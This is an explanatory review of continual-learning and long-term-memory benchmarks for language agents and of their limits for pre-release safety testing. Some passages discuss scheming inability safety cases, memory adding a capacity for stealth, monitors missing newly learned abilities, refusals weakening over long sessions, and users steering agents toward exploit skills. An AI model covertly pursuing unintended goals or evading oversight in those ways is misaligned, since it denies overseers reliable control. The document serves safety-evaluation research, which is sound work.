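# Lifelong-learning and long-term-memory benchmarks for language agents, and what they teach about safety testing

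## Why does it matter to a safety assessment whether an agent learns after release?

A language agent is a language model that can use tools to act in an environment. The model writes a command, such as a database query or a file edit, then a program executes it and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next command. Developers usually test an agent for dangerous abilities before releasing it. But many agents now carry something over from one task to the next, and an agent with six months of notes may manage work that a fresh copy could not. Researchers have built benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to measure this improvement, mostly to compare learning methods. Safety assessors need them to judge whether results from the tested agent still hold for the agent in use.

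### Learning without retraining

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and developers normally freeze them at release. An agent with frozen weights can still improve because its output also depends on the text the model reads, which can include what the agent produced in earlier work.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Continual Learning Bench*. An agent must answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews, whose tables and columns have cryptic names. Prices for electronics are in whole cents and prices for other goods are in dollars, so an agent that misses this will report an average electronics price a hundred times too high. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that keeps what it found while answering the first questions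 needs few queries for the later ones. In the researchers' simplified illustration, it needs a quarter as many by the tenth question. Halfway through the actual task, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned wrong.

The agent can retain this information without anyone retraining the model. The record of earlier queries can stay in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can read at once. The agent can also write memories, which are notes kept outside the model for later use, such as "electronics prices are in cents". Or it can save a working procedure, such as a query that converts cents to dollars, in a skill library. A skill library is a collection of procedures, written as code or instructions, that an agent can reuse and add to. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, uses a skill library.

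Accumulated state is everything an agent carries from earlier tasks into the next one: conversation history, files, memories, skills or changed weights. In a stateful run, researchers keep that state from task to task. In a stateless run, they give the same agent the same tasks but erase the state before each one. The gain is the difference between the two scores. A test has a cold start if the agent begins with no accumulated state, and a warm start if it begins with state built up beforehand.

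How much an agent benefits from its notes depends heavily on the model that writes them. For *The components of agent memory* (2026), Anthropic gave several Claude models the same database task. Each question started a new session, the agent saw the correct answer after responding, and it could carry only a directory of notes to the next question. According to a Chinese technology press report, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 filled the directory with scattered, unchecked guesses and often did not read them. Opus 5, a later model, mostly recorded rules and the reasons to trust them. Adding an instruction to read the notes first and test each guess about what had gone wrong nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4.6 without that instruction would have badly underestimated what the same weights could do with notes.

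### Does memory count as continual learning?

Continual learning is the usual name for improvement through experience that goes on after release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, divide it into three levels according to what changes:

- **Within a session (CL1).** Information builds up in the context window over the turns of one session, and it goes when the session ends.
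- **Through an external store (CL2).** The system writes to a store outside the model and reads from it in later sessions. Chatbot memories and skill libraries belong here.
- **Through changed weights (CL3).** Experience after release alters the system's own parameters, and the change persists.

One system can combine several levels. The database agent works at CL1 if it answers all 40 questions in one long conversation, and at CL2 if it starts a new conversation for each question and carries over only its notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues contrast all these levels with a frozen system, which gives the same distribution of answers to a query no matter who asks it or when.

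Four months or so earlier, Fazl Barez had drawn the boundary much more tightly, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). There only changed weights count. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is looking something up, on this view, and its model is the same as before. (Barez is also one of the authors of the later paper, so these are hardly rival camps.)

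The narrow definition reflects a real difference in how people can repair harm. Someone can delete a stored document that causes harm, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The weights also hold the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and further learning could overwrite it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) treats memory as a form of continual learning but agrees that developers can revise or version single records in an external store, while tracing and deleting one experience is much harder once an update has spread it across the weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial system that stores memories as files with an audit log and lets developers roll them back to an earlier version.

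However, deletion only helps once somebody knows which note to delete. In another experiment that 机器之心 describes, Claude played the game *Pokémon Red* and recorded a landmark on the wrong side of a mountain. Working from that note, it fell back to an earlier road three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a separate review that compared the notes with the session records and found the error. With the corrected note, the agent got through. The mistake was easy to fix, but the agent kept relying on the note until something outside the run prompted a check.

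The definition also determines whether the problem is here yet. Barez wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably some way off. If memory counts, it had already arrived. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memories, either automatically or with a person approving the changes. Harvey, a company that uses these agents for legal work, reported that completion rates rose about sixfold in its own tests as agents remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. This is a customer's figure on a vendor's page, and it implies that the agents had been finishing at most about one task in six. Still, a change of that size is hard to describe as merely retrieving simple facts, such as a user's name.

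The broader definition is more useful for deciding whether a test result still holds, because the database agent's score changes even though its weights stay fixed.

### How a test result expires

An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do the dangerous thing. For example, a developer might argue that a model is safe to release because it stays below every capability threshold on a list. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify a release, would probably rely on inability arguments.

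The evidence for such an argument usually comes from a fixed snapshot of the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues model a system's output to a query *x* as a draw from a probability distribution *p*( · | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, including its earlier inputs and outputs, its memories and its weights. A test before release samples outputs with *z* at its starting value. After forty sessions with one user, the agent has a different *z*, and with another user it has a third. The evaluators' report does not directly describe the agent in any of these later states. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) had already required developers to show that a system would stay incapable even as it learned during deployment.

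Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easily this requirement is overlooked. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers, after three months on the argument, could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also included long-term memory, tools and the surrounding software. They also wanted the company to state what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a later safety case that inherited part of DeepMind's argument. It lists the possibility that memory and accumulated context might add a capacity for stealth that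 the evaluated model lacked, rates that doubt as high and leaves it unresolved. The paper adds that doubts about inability do less damage to a case that rests mainly on monitoring and other controls, which is a reason not to rely on an inability argument alone.

Ordinary use could be enough to make an agent differ from the one that was tested. Barez imagines a coding assistant that passes its tests and then spends six months working with security researchers, who have good reason to discuss vulnerabilities. The assistant becomes better at exploiting them, though no one intended this. In Barez's example the assistant's weights change, but an assistant that kept good notes on the same conversations might gain some of the same ability. An attacker could also steer the process, for instance through a series of tutoring requests that each look harmless.

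The evidence for these effects is uneven. Researchers have documented both kinds of change that worry Pacchiardi and colleagues within a single session, where abilities decline as the context grows long and refusals weaken over many turns. For external stores and changing weights, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue mostly by analogy with deliberate retraining, where training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour has made it misbehave much more widely. Gains in ability from stored notes are better supported, as the database task shows, and newer models seem to take better notes. After about ten thousand steps of *Pokémon Red*, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 memory files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files and a top-level summary, and had won four badges. Fable 5 is also a stronger model in other respects, so the comparison cannot show how much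 of its progress came from the notes.

### The case for leaving evaluation as it is

Evaluators already look beyond the released snapshot by retraining models on dangerous tasks and attacking them with hostile prompts to find out what else they could do. Some people therefore accept that agents change but doubt that evaluation has to change too. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this work has the right aim but ignores what is known about how people will use a particular system. These tests do offer some evidence about later learning. If a model still fails after training on expert demonstrations of a task, there is less reason to expect that a folder of notes will help it succeed. But this inference depends on the quality of the demonstrations, and Clymer and colleagues warn that a system might succeed by a strategy the demonstrations never covered.

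Others would rely on filters and monitors during deployment. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect these to keep catching plainly harmful outputs but to miss new abilities or detect them too late, partly because developers calibrate the monitors on the version they released. Another suggestion is to run a full set of tests after every learning step, as experimenters can in older research on machines that learn one task after another. That works for a single learner with well-defined tasks but is impractical for a general-purpose agent that learns separately from each of its users. Some also argue that thorough testing is already impossible, since users can build new agents around any released model. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that this is another reason to study how agents develop.

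The most pessimistic view is that no general-purpose learning system can be made predictable. Tiny differences in early experience might grow until forecasting fails, or an agent might settle into a pattern of behaviour unlike anything in the test histories. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that this may be true and say that only experiments will settle it. A single run can prove that an agent is able to reach a dangerous state, but no number of harmless runs can rule out that some other history would have led there.

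### Three families of benchmark

Most experiments are of three kinds. A task stream gives one agent a sequence of tasks in a set order, as with the 40 database questions. Long-conversation tests, such as LoCoMo, supply a long history and measure how accurately a system recalls it. In open-ended skill acquisition, usually set in Minecraft, an agent explores a large world and builds a library of skills as it goes.

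For a result from any of these benchmarks, a safety assessor can ask what the agent could come to do given enough helpful experience, and how well the test represents deployment. A design that helps answer one question can easily make the other harder to answer. In Anthropic's version of the database task, the agent sees the correct answer after every question, which gives it an excellent chance to show how far it can improve. But many users will never correct an agent's work that carefully, and some will correct it wrongly.

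## How do benchmarks arrange tasks into a sequence?

The designers of a task stream choose the tasks and their order, what feedback the agent gets, what it may store and when to score it. How closely the tasks are related probably matters most, because stored experience is only useful if a later task calls for it. Here are two invented streams for an agent that works for a wholesaler:

| Task | Related stream | Unrelated stream |
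|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a function that puts every supplier's dates into one format | Write a function that puts every supplier's dates into one format |
| 2 | Write a function that matches invoices to orders | Find the broken links on the company website |
| 3 | List the invoices the company paid more than 30 days late | Summarise the lease on a warehouse |
| 4 | Work out the late fees the company owes each supplier | Resize the product photos |

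In the related stream, an agent that keeps its work starts task 3 with two working functions, and by task 4 it already has the list of late invoices. In the unrelated stream, nothing it did earlier helps it resize photos, so an agent with perfect memory should do no better there than one with none.

### Where the tasks come from

The easiest way to build a sequence is to reuse an existing dataset. *StreamBench* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2024) shuffled seven existing datasets with a fixed random seed, told the agent only whether each answer was right, and averaged its score over the whole sequence. Questions from the same dataset tend to resemble each other, but nobody had arranged for one to help with the next.

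A benchmark can also take its order from real work. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) uses issues reported in real software projects and keeps each project's issues in the order they arose. Tasks from the same project share a codebase but may overlap only loosely. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026), a commentary on the benchmark, argues that an earlier fix will rarely serve as a template for a later one, and that the agent is more likely to benefit from knowing how the project's parts fit together and how its tests work.

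Researchers who want to control what tasks have in common usually have to construct the tasks themselves. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this for *LifelongAgentBench*, which has three environments. In the 500 database tasks, the agent reads or changes a table by writing SQL, the standard language for database queries. In the 500 operating-system tasks, it types commands into a Linux computer, for example to create user accounts or edit files. In the 396 knowledge-graph tasks, it answers questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a network of stored facts.

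Each task is labelled with the skills it requires. The database environment has 22 skills, such as sorting by one column or nesting one query inside another, and the operating-system environment has 29, one for each command. To make a database task, Zheng and colleagues drew a set of skills, favouring those that had appeared less often, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 write a query that used them. They ran each query on a synthetic database and threw out the ones that failed. They kept 500 of 1,306 candidates, with every skill appearing at least 20 times. They also checked a tenth of the tasks by hand.

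The skill lists give a measure of how related two tasks are. If one task needs *a* skills, another needs *b*, and they share *s*, then the shared skills make up *s*/*a* of the first task's skills and *s*/*b* of the second's. Relatedness is the harmonic mean of these two proportions, which simplifies to 2*s*/(*a* + *b*). For example, a four-skill task and a two-skill task that share two skills have a relatedness of 4/6, or about 0.67.

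This is easy to compute, but it does not measure how much one task helps with another. If two queries both sort by one column, a model that can already sort gains nothing from doing the first. The wholesaler's agent benefits from task 1 because the suppliers use peculiar date formats, which it could not work out from general programming knowledge.

The agent then does the tasks one at a time in a fixed order. Earlier agent benchmarks such as AgentBench and WebArena ran many tasks in parallel to save time. That works when tasks are independent, but here the order determines what earlier work the agent can draw on. After each task the software deletes the database table or destroys the simulated Linux computer, so damage from one task cannot affect the next. Only the agent's record of its own work carries over. Its only feedback is a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure when it submits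 an answer.

### Why replaying past successes disappointed

Zheng and colleagues tested a simple kind of memory called experience replay. The system saves the full record of every task the agent completes successfully, and pastes the most recent records into the prompt for the next task. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, the success rates were:

| Past successes in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
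|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 19% | 41% | 73% | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| Operating system | 43% | 46% | 50% | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| Knowledge graph | 28% | 35% | 33% | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

The small Llama improved sharply on the database tasks, probably because the past records showed it how to lay out its answers. Four records brought it almost level with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about the same size that scored 74% with no past records, and sixty more added only five points. Four examples are unlikely to have taught the model SQL, and breaking the required format is one of the four common kinds of failure that Zheng and colleagues describe.

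Stronger models gained less from the records, and some got worse. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 82% with no records to 71% with four. It had room to improve, since Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct started at 81% and reached 90% with 64 records.

One reason for the poor results is the length of the input. Sixteen records of knowledge-graph tasks brought the small Llama's average input to about 56,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and in the main experiment that many records exhausted the hardware's memory. Another reason is that the system chose the latest successes, whether or not they resembled the task at hand. An agent that needed to sort a table might be reading four records about deleting rows. Zheng and colleagues had a measure of relatedness, but this method of replay did not use it.

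To fix this, they split the records among several prompts and chose the final answer by vote. With 16 database records, one per prompt, the small Llama scored 75%, against 61% with all 16 in one prompt, and the average input fell from about 17,900 tokens to 2,900. However, the model also scored 75% in the main experiment with all 16 records in one prompt, apparently under the same conditions. The gain from voting is therefore no larger than the unexplained difference between two runs without voting.

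Later work gives more support to the relevance explanation. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a stored rule for repairing a mistake improved overall performance when the agent retrieved it only for the kind of task it came from, but caused losses when retrieved for every task.

Results also depend on what goes into the memory. In *Evo-Memory*, Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) tested ExpRAG, which retrieves the past tasks most similar to the current one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 59% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. When the memory held failures as well as successes, its success rate fell to 25%. Another of their methods, ReMem, has the model prune and reorganise its memory as it works, and its success rate fell only from 66% to 57%.

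Agents that summarise their experience can also do badly late in a stream even when their early records contain everything they need. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares lessons that a model distilled from a whole pool of records at once with lessons that it revised batch by batch, as an agent in use would have to. The batch-by-batch lessons led to scores 17 to 38 points lower.

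### Streams with reuse built in

If an agent fails to improve on a stream, the cause might be its memory or the tasks. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, separate these causes by building two kinds of stream. In a compositional stream, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or ways of working that later tasks can reuse. A naive stream does not guarantee this, although its tasks may overlap by chance. The wholesaler's two streams give a small example of each kind.

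The benchmark covers coding, deep research, and language understanding and reasoning. Its coding problems come from *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which pairs simple programming problems with harder ones that use the simple problem's solution. If the simple problem comes earlier in the stream, an agent with a memory can look up its earlier answer when solving the harder one. The research questions come from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents that includes supporting evidence and deliberately chosen distractors.

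Shu and colleagues also built a memory system, MemProbe, to find out which parts of a memory's design matter. It stores records of past interactions, general insights drawn from them and reusable skills, and it filters out experiences that seem unreliable before adding them to its long-term store. They compared it with several existing systems and with ReAct, an agent that carries no memory between tasks. Wizwand's *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gives these accuracies for coding:

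| System | Naive stream | Compositional stream |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (no memory between tasks) | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| MemProbe | 43.1% | 66.7% |
| ExpRAG | 39.6% | 62.5% |
| ReMem | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 35.4% | 48.6% |
| LangMem | 39.6% | 44.4% |
| Mem0 | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.5% | 39.6% |

On the naive stream, all seven memory systems scored below the agent without one, but on the compositional stream four beat it, MemProbe by 22 points. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores reusable procedures, was the best of the seven on the naive stream and the worst on the compositional one. The underlying problem set, BigCodeBench-Lite Pro, has only 57 problems according to *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro*, so a gap of a point or two means little, but MemProbe's results on the two streams differ by far more than that.

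Results on deep research tasks show a similar pattern. Wizwand's *SOTA Complex Task Solving benchmarks and papers with code* lists a best accuracy of 55% on the naive stream and 90% on the compositional one. This comparison is looser, because the two scores come from different systems and the questions in one stream may be easier.

### What a flat curve leaves open

If an agent's scores stay level across a hundred unrelated tasks, that is no evidence about its ability to learn. The gain on such a sequence should be about zero for any agent, even a fast learner, or slightly negative if old notes get in the way. A developer therefore can't use the level scores in an inability argument to claim that the agent does not learn from experience and that the test before release still describes the agent in use.

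Few real streams offer as little reusable experience as that, but the same problem arises in milder forms. Wei and colleagues measured how similar the tasks within each of their datasets were by converting the text of each task into a list of numbers and checking how tightly the lists clustered. ReMem's gain correlated with this similarity, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gains were large on household tasks, which repeat the same few patterns, and small on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. *AdMem* (2026) also finds that the benefit of memory depends on how much transferable experience a set of tasks contains, and that adding a memory of procedures often makes performance worse.

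An assessor can check for this with a positive control, a case where the effect should appear if the test can detect it. The simplest is to run other memory systems on the same stream. If one of them improves and the agent under test does not, the flat curve is evidence about that agent. If none improves, the stream may contain nothing useful to learn. The naive coding stream in AGENTCL would fail this check, since none of the seven memory systems beat the agent without memory. Without the compositional stream for comparison, a reader could easily have concluded that memory is useless for coding.

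### When reuse is too convenient

The compositional stream has the opposite fault. In the invented example, the agent needs its date function again two tasks after writing it, and the function works perfectly. A real wholesaler's agent might write the function in March and need it again in June, after forty other jobs, when one supplier has switched to a new date format. It would have to remember that the function exists, find it, and notice that it no longer handles every supplier's dates.

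AGENTCL's results suggest that this convenience accounts for much of the improvement. After each stream, Shu and colleagues tested agents on held-out coding problems. The listed accuracy was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one. The compositional stream had helped a lot with its own later tasks, but it left agents hardly any better at new problems than the naive stream did, as one would expect if they had mostly kept particular solutions. Wizwand's coding page also lists a comparison run, labelled as including the subtask's solution, that scored 59.0%. If the label means what it seems to, giving agents the earlier answer produces most of the improvement without any learning.

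Task selection can exaggerate the value of experience in less obvious ways. Zheng and colleagues left out operating-system tasks that needed eight commands or fewer, because replay barely helped with them in early trials. That makes sense for a study of replay, but a lot of ordinary computer work is short. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a test for agents acting in a physical setting, has the agent complete two related basic tasks for each advanced one. The researchers have therefore already done part of the search for relevant experience, which an agent in use would have to do itself.

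For some safety questions, though, the tasks should be arranged so that the agent can easily reuse what it has learned. A user who wants to lead an agent towards a dangerous task can choose easy steps and put them in the most helpful order. An assessor worried about such a user should prefer a compositional stream. The result estimates what deliberate teaching could achieve, but it would poorly predict what the agent will learn from routine work, such as a year of processing invoices.

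Several recent benchmarks use an intermediate design. Asawa and colleagues chose tasks that share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase, which the agent has to discover. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026) mixes all 301 of their task instances with 97 banking tasks from another benchmark and does not tell the agent which tasks belong together. The agent can still benefit from experience, but only if it works out where each piece applies.

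*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has agents carry out a stream of small machine-learning projects, usually with 30 minutes for each. The projects in a stream share some structure but differ in their data or in what the agent must predict, so the agent cannot resubmit an old solution. One stream consists of equations that become simpler after a suitable change of variables, often because they have a symmetry. The researchers included an equation without the symmetry to test whether agents check that an old lesson still holds before applying it.

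They also scored the agents throughout each project. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents that had kept their experience led fresh copies by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Most of these comparisons use a single pair of runs, but the early lead appeared in all five. If the agents had been scored only at the end, experience would have seemed hardly to matter. That conclusion might be right for an argument that an agent cannot do a task at all, but it would be badly misleading for one that relies on the agent being too slow.

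## What do tests of long conversational memory measure?

An agent can only benefit from earlier experience if it still has some record of it. Tests of long conversational memory check for this record by asking questions instead of setting tasks. The system under test reads a long history of conversations and stores whatever its designers chose to keep. Researchers then compare its answers to questions about the history with a key. In a simple case, a user says in an early session that she lives in Leeds and says months later that she has moved to Bristol, and the question is where she lives now.

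The system does no other work during the test. It usually didn't take part in the conversations, and its answers don't affect anything that happens next.

### LoCoMo, LongMemEval and BEAM

Maharana and colleagues published LoCoMo in 2024. The released version contains ten synthetic dialogues of roughly 16,000 tokens each, spread over many sessions. Tanguturi (2026), in *ATANT v1.1*, sorts its 1,986 questions into five groups:

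| What the question requires | Questions |
|---|---|
| Finding a single stated fact | 282 |
| Working out a date or duration | 321 |
| Making an inference or a guess | 96 |
| Understanding what a speaker did or felt | 841 |
| Recognising that the dialogue gives no answer | 446 |

LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. The history is about 115,000 tokens long in the small setting, LongMemEval-S, and about 1.5 million in the large one. The questions test whether an assistant can find a stated fact, combine facts from several sessions, reason about time, use the latest version of a fact that has changed, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

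BEAM uses longer conversations, some exceeding a million tokens. It tests the abilities in LongMemEval as well as summarising, putting events in order, resolving contradictions, and following instructions or preferences that the user gave earlier. Its 100,000-token setting, BEAM-100K, has 20 conversations with 20 questions each.

Despite these lengths, few questions draw on much of the history. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. A good score mostly means a system can find one or two relevant passages in a long text.

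### Is a memory system better than searching the transcript?

Many memory systems use a language model to rewrite conversations as summaries, lists of facts or linked notes. In October 2026, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, compared six of these systems with a simpler method that leaves the transcript as it is. When a question arrives, a search model ranks the original messages by how close they are to it in meaning, and the answering model reads the top ten. The answering model was the fairly small Qwen3-30B throughout. The scores, out of 100, were:

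| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript search, stronger search model | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| Transcript search, weaker search model | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 |
| Transcript pasted into the prompt | 22.2 | 24.4 |

No memory system beat the best transcript search on either benchmark, but on LongMemEval-S this result depended on the search model. With the weaker model, LightMem would have scored slightly higher than transcript search, and a reader might have concluded that rewriting the conversation was worthwhile.

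Zhou and colleagues then gave every method the same search models and the same limits on how much text the answering model could read. Transcript search still did best overall. The memory systems were more competitive when the answering model was very small or could read only a little text. They were also better at detecting when the history did not contain the answer. The best of them led by 6.7 points on LongMemEval-S and 15 on BEAM-100K, but these comparisons used only 30 and 40 questions, respectively.

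The researchers bypassed the search step to find out where the memory systems went wrong. BEAM records which messages support each answer, so they could give the answering model those messages, or the notes that a memory system had made from them. For four of the six systems, the model answered much worse from the notes than from the original messages, which suggests that the rewriting had lost something important. The other two, MemoryBank and A-Mem, had kept nearly everything, but they scored 21 to 22 points lower when they had to search for it themselves. A-Mem also needed about three and a half hours to process each LongMemEval-S history, while transcript search needs no such preparation.

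A low recall score may reflect a poor memory system more than a limit on what the agent could recall with a better one. Anyone building on a released model can add transcript search with few resources, so an evaluator who wants to know how much an agent could recall should try it before reporting a low score.

### Memories that are no longer true

A system that keeps every message also keeps the outdated ones. Uddin and colleagues built the Memora benchmark to test whether systems stop using information after it has changed. They invented ten people, including a software engineer and a designer, and simulated how each one's preferences, activities and goals developed. Language models turned the simulated events into conversations with an assistant. The histories average 155 sessions for a week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. About a fifth of the changes to what the assistant should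 remember are deletions.

The questions ask a system to remember something, to reason from several memories or to recommend something. Each comes with a list of current facts that the answer should reflect and outdated ones that it should leave out. If *P* is the share of current facts present, *F* is the share of outdated facts left out, and *w* is the outdated facts as a share of the whole list, then the score is

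max(0, *P* − *w*(1 − *F*)).

Suppose a user who has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films asks for a suggestion, and the list has three current preferences and this one old one. An answer that fits the current preferences but also relies on the old one has *P* = 1, *F* = 0 and *w* = 1/4, so it scores 0.75. A marker who checked only for current facts would have given it full marks. (An outdated memory can do worse than spoil a film suggestion, for instance if a user has withdrawn permission for something.)

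Scores were much lower on longer histories. A-Mem's score for remembering fell from 72 out of 100 on the weekly histories to 41 on the quarterly ones. The best score for reasoning, by LangMem, fell from 30 to 11. Memory systems also relied more on outdated facts as the history grew. Their average penalty for this, summed over the three kinds of question, rose from 18 to 30 points out of a possible 300. On the monthly histories, Nemori ranked behind both MemoryOS and A-Mem before the penalty and ahead of both after it.

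Language models that read the history directly showed the opposite trend, and their average penalty fell from 33 points to 18. This happened because the longer histories no longer fitted in their context windows, so they lost current and outdated facts alike, not because they got better at ignoring old facts. All the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, to write their answers, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble came from the memory and how much from the model.

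### How far can the scores be trusted?

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) concludes that LongMemEval-S tests the context window rather than memory. Many current models can read between 200,000 and a million tokens at once, so the whole LongMemEval-S history fits in the context window and a system can answer without storing anything. A LoCoMo dialogue would fit many times over.

That objection goes a little far, because a model may read a text badly even when the text fits in its context window. When Zhou and colleagues gave their model the latest 100,000 tokens of each history, it answered only 22% of the questions correctly. Penfield Labs itself cites a test in which GPT-4o scored 60% with the full history and 84% with a memory system that compressed it. The benchmark still separated good methods from bad ones for those models, though it will probably do so less as models get better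 at reading long texts. The objection matters more for testing what an agent retains, because a system that passes by reading the whole history at once has not shown that it would retain anything after the session ended.

The answer keys also contain mistakes. Several papers repeat the estimate that about 6.4% of LoCoMo's answers are wrong. *DolphinBench* (2026) credits it to Penfield Labs, while Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, cite a comment on LoCoMo's code repository. The figure matches Penfield Labs' audit, which found 99 errors in 1,540 questions, all of LoCoMo except the questions with no answer in the dialogue. Repeating the estimate doesn't add evidence for it, but *LazyMem* (2026) provides better support because its developers did their own check and found 19 wrong answers, apparently among 314 questions, or about 6%.

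Some of the errors in the answer key would make even a good system lose marks. One answer in the key is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker only says "this beauty" and the image caption only mentions a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the search phrase used to find a stock photo. In 24 questions, the key credits a remark to the wrong speaker. Penfield Labs estimates that a perfect system would score about 93.6%, so a system that scores higher is presumably repeating some of the key's mistakes or benefiting from lenient marking.

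Tanguturi found that 444 of the 446 questions with no answer have a blank in the key, and that a LoCoMo scoring program distributed with Mem0 marks any response wrong when the key is blank. A system that correctly declines to answer therefore gets the same mark as one that makes something up. Tanguturi is promoting a rival benchmark, but a co-founder of Mem0 has also said that the proper protocol leaves these questions out. Under either procedure, the scores don't measure whether a system admits that it doesn't know.

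Another language model usually marks the answers. Penfield Labs gave LoCoMo's usual judge, GPT-4o-mini, deliberately wrong answers that stayed on the right topic, and it accepted 63% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but often accepted vague answers. Judges have done much better in tests on ordinary answers. *EvalMem* (2026) reports that a newer judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with human markers 96.7% of the time. In *A-TMA* (2026), an open model agreed with a human on only 72% of 50 LoCoMo answers when both could choose "partially correct", but most of the disagreements were about partial credit. When partially correct answers counted as acceptable, the two agreed on 93% of 100 answers from two benchmarks.

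These results are compatible, since most ordinary answers are plainly right or wrong and vague ones are harder to judge. The 63% error rate is for answers designed to fool the judge, so it doesn't support Penfield Labs' claim that score differences smaller than 63% can't be interpreted. But a system that finds the right conversation and misses the detail will produce the same kind of vague answer, so the judge is likely to inflate the scores of weak systems most.

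Finally, some questions test inference more than memory. Petrov and colleagues, who sell a memory system, cite a LoCoMo question about John's financial status. The answer in the key is "middle-class or wealthy", and the only evidence is John's remark that his children have so much while others don't. *Mnemosyne* (2025) objects to a question about what John's degree might be. Its system answered mechanical engineering, which the paper argues the conversation supported, but the answer in the key is political science or something similar. These criticisms are fair, but the category these questions belong to has only 96 questions, about 6% of the 1,540 that researchers normally score.

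*DolphinBench* points out the more general danger that a system may answer a question correctly without using memory. An evaluator can check for this by asking the questions without the history. If the score hardly changes, the test has measured what the model already knew or could guess.

### Tasks that depend on earlier sessions

None of these benchmarks requires a system to do anything with what it recalls. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MemoryArena to test whether a system can use what it recalls. Each task is a series of subtasks, each in a separate session. Memory is empty at the start of a task. After every session, the software stores a record of what the agent did, and before the next one it retrieves whatever seems relevant.

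In one shopping task, agents bought a compact soundbar in the second session and had to choose a television wall mount in the third. The instructions said that compact soundbars go with articulating mounts and must not go with low-profile ones, but didn't say which soundbar the agents had bought. An agent with its full history in the prompt chose correctly. Another agent relied on a keyword search and bought a low-profile mount after the search failed to return the soundbar's details.

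In the travel tasks, one person's itinerary is already fixed and other travellers join one at a time, with requests such as a hotel rated higher than Rebecca's. The web-search tasks add one condition at a time to a description of something the agent must identify. For the mathematics and physics tasks, experts divided research papers into series of results, with later results building on earlier ones. There are 701 tasks in total, and they take 57 actions on average.

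He and colleagues tested thirteen set-ups. Four were models with the full history in the prompt, five were memory systems and four searched stored records. These are the lowest and highest success rates among the thirteen:

| Domain | Tasks | Sessions per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | 0–12% |
| Group travel | 270 | 5–9 | 0% |
| Web search | 221 | 2–16 | 2–28% |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2–16 | 11–25% |
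| Physics | 20 | 2–12 | 25–60% |

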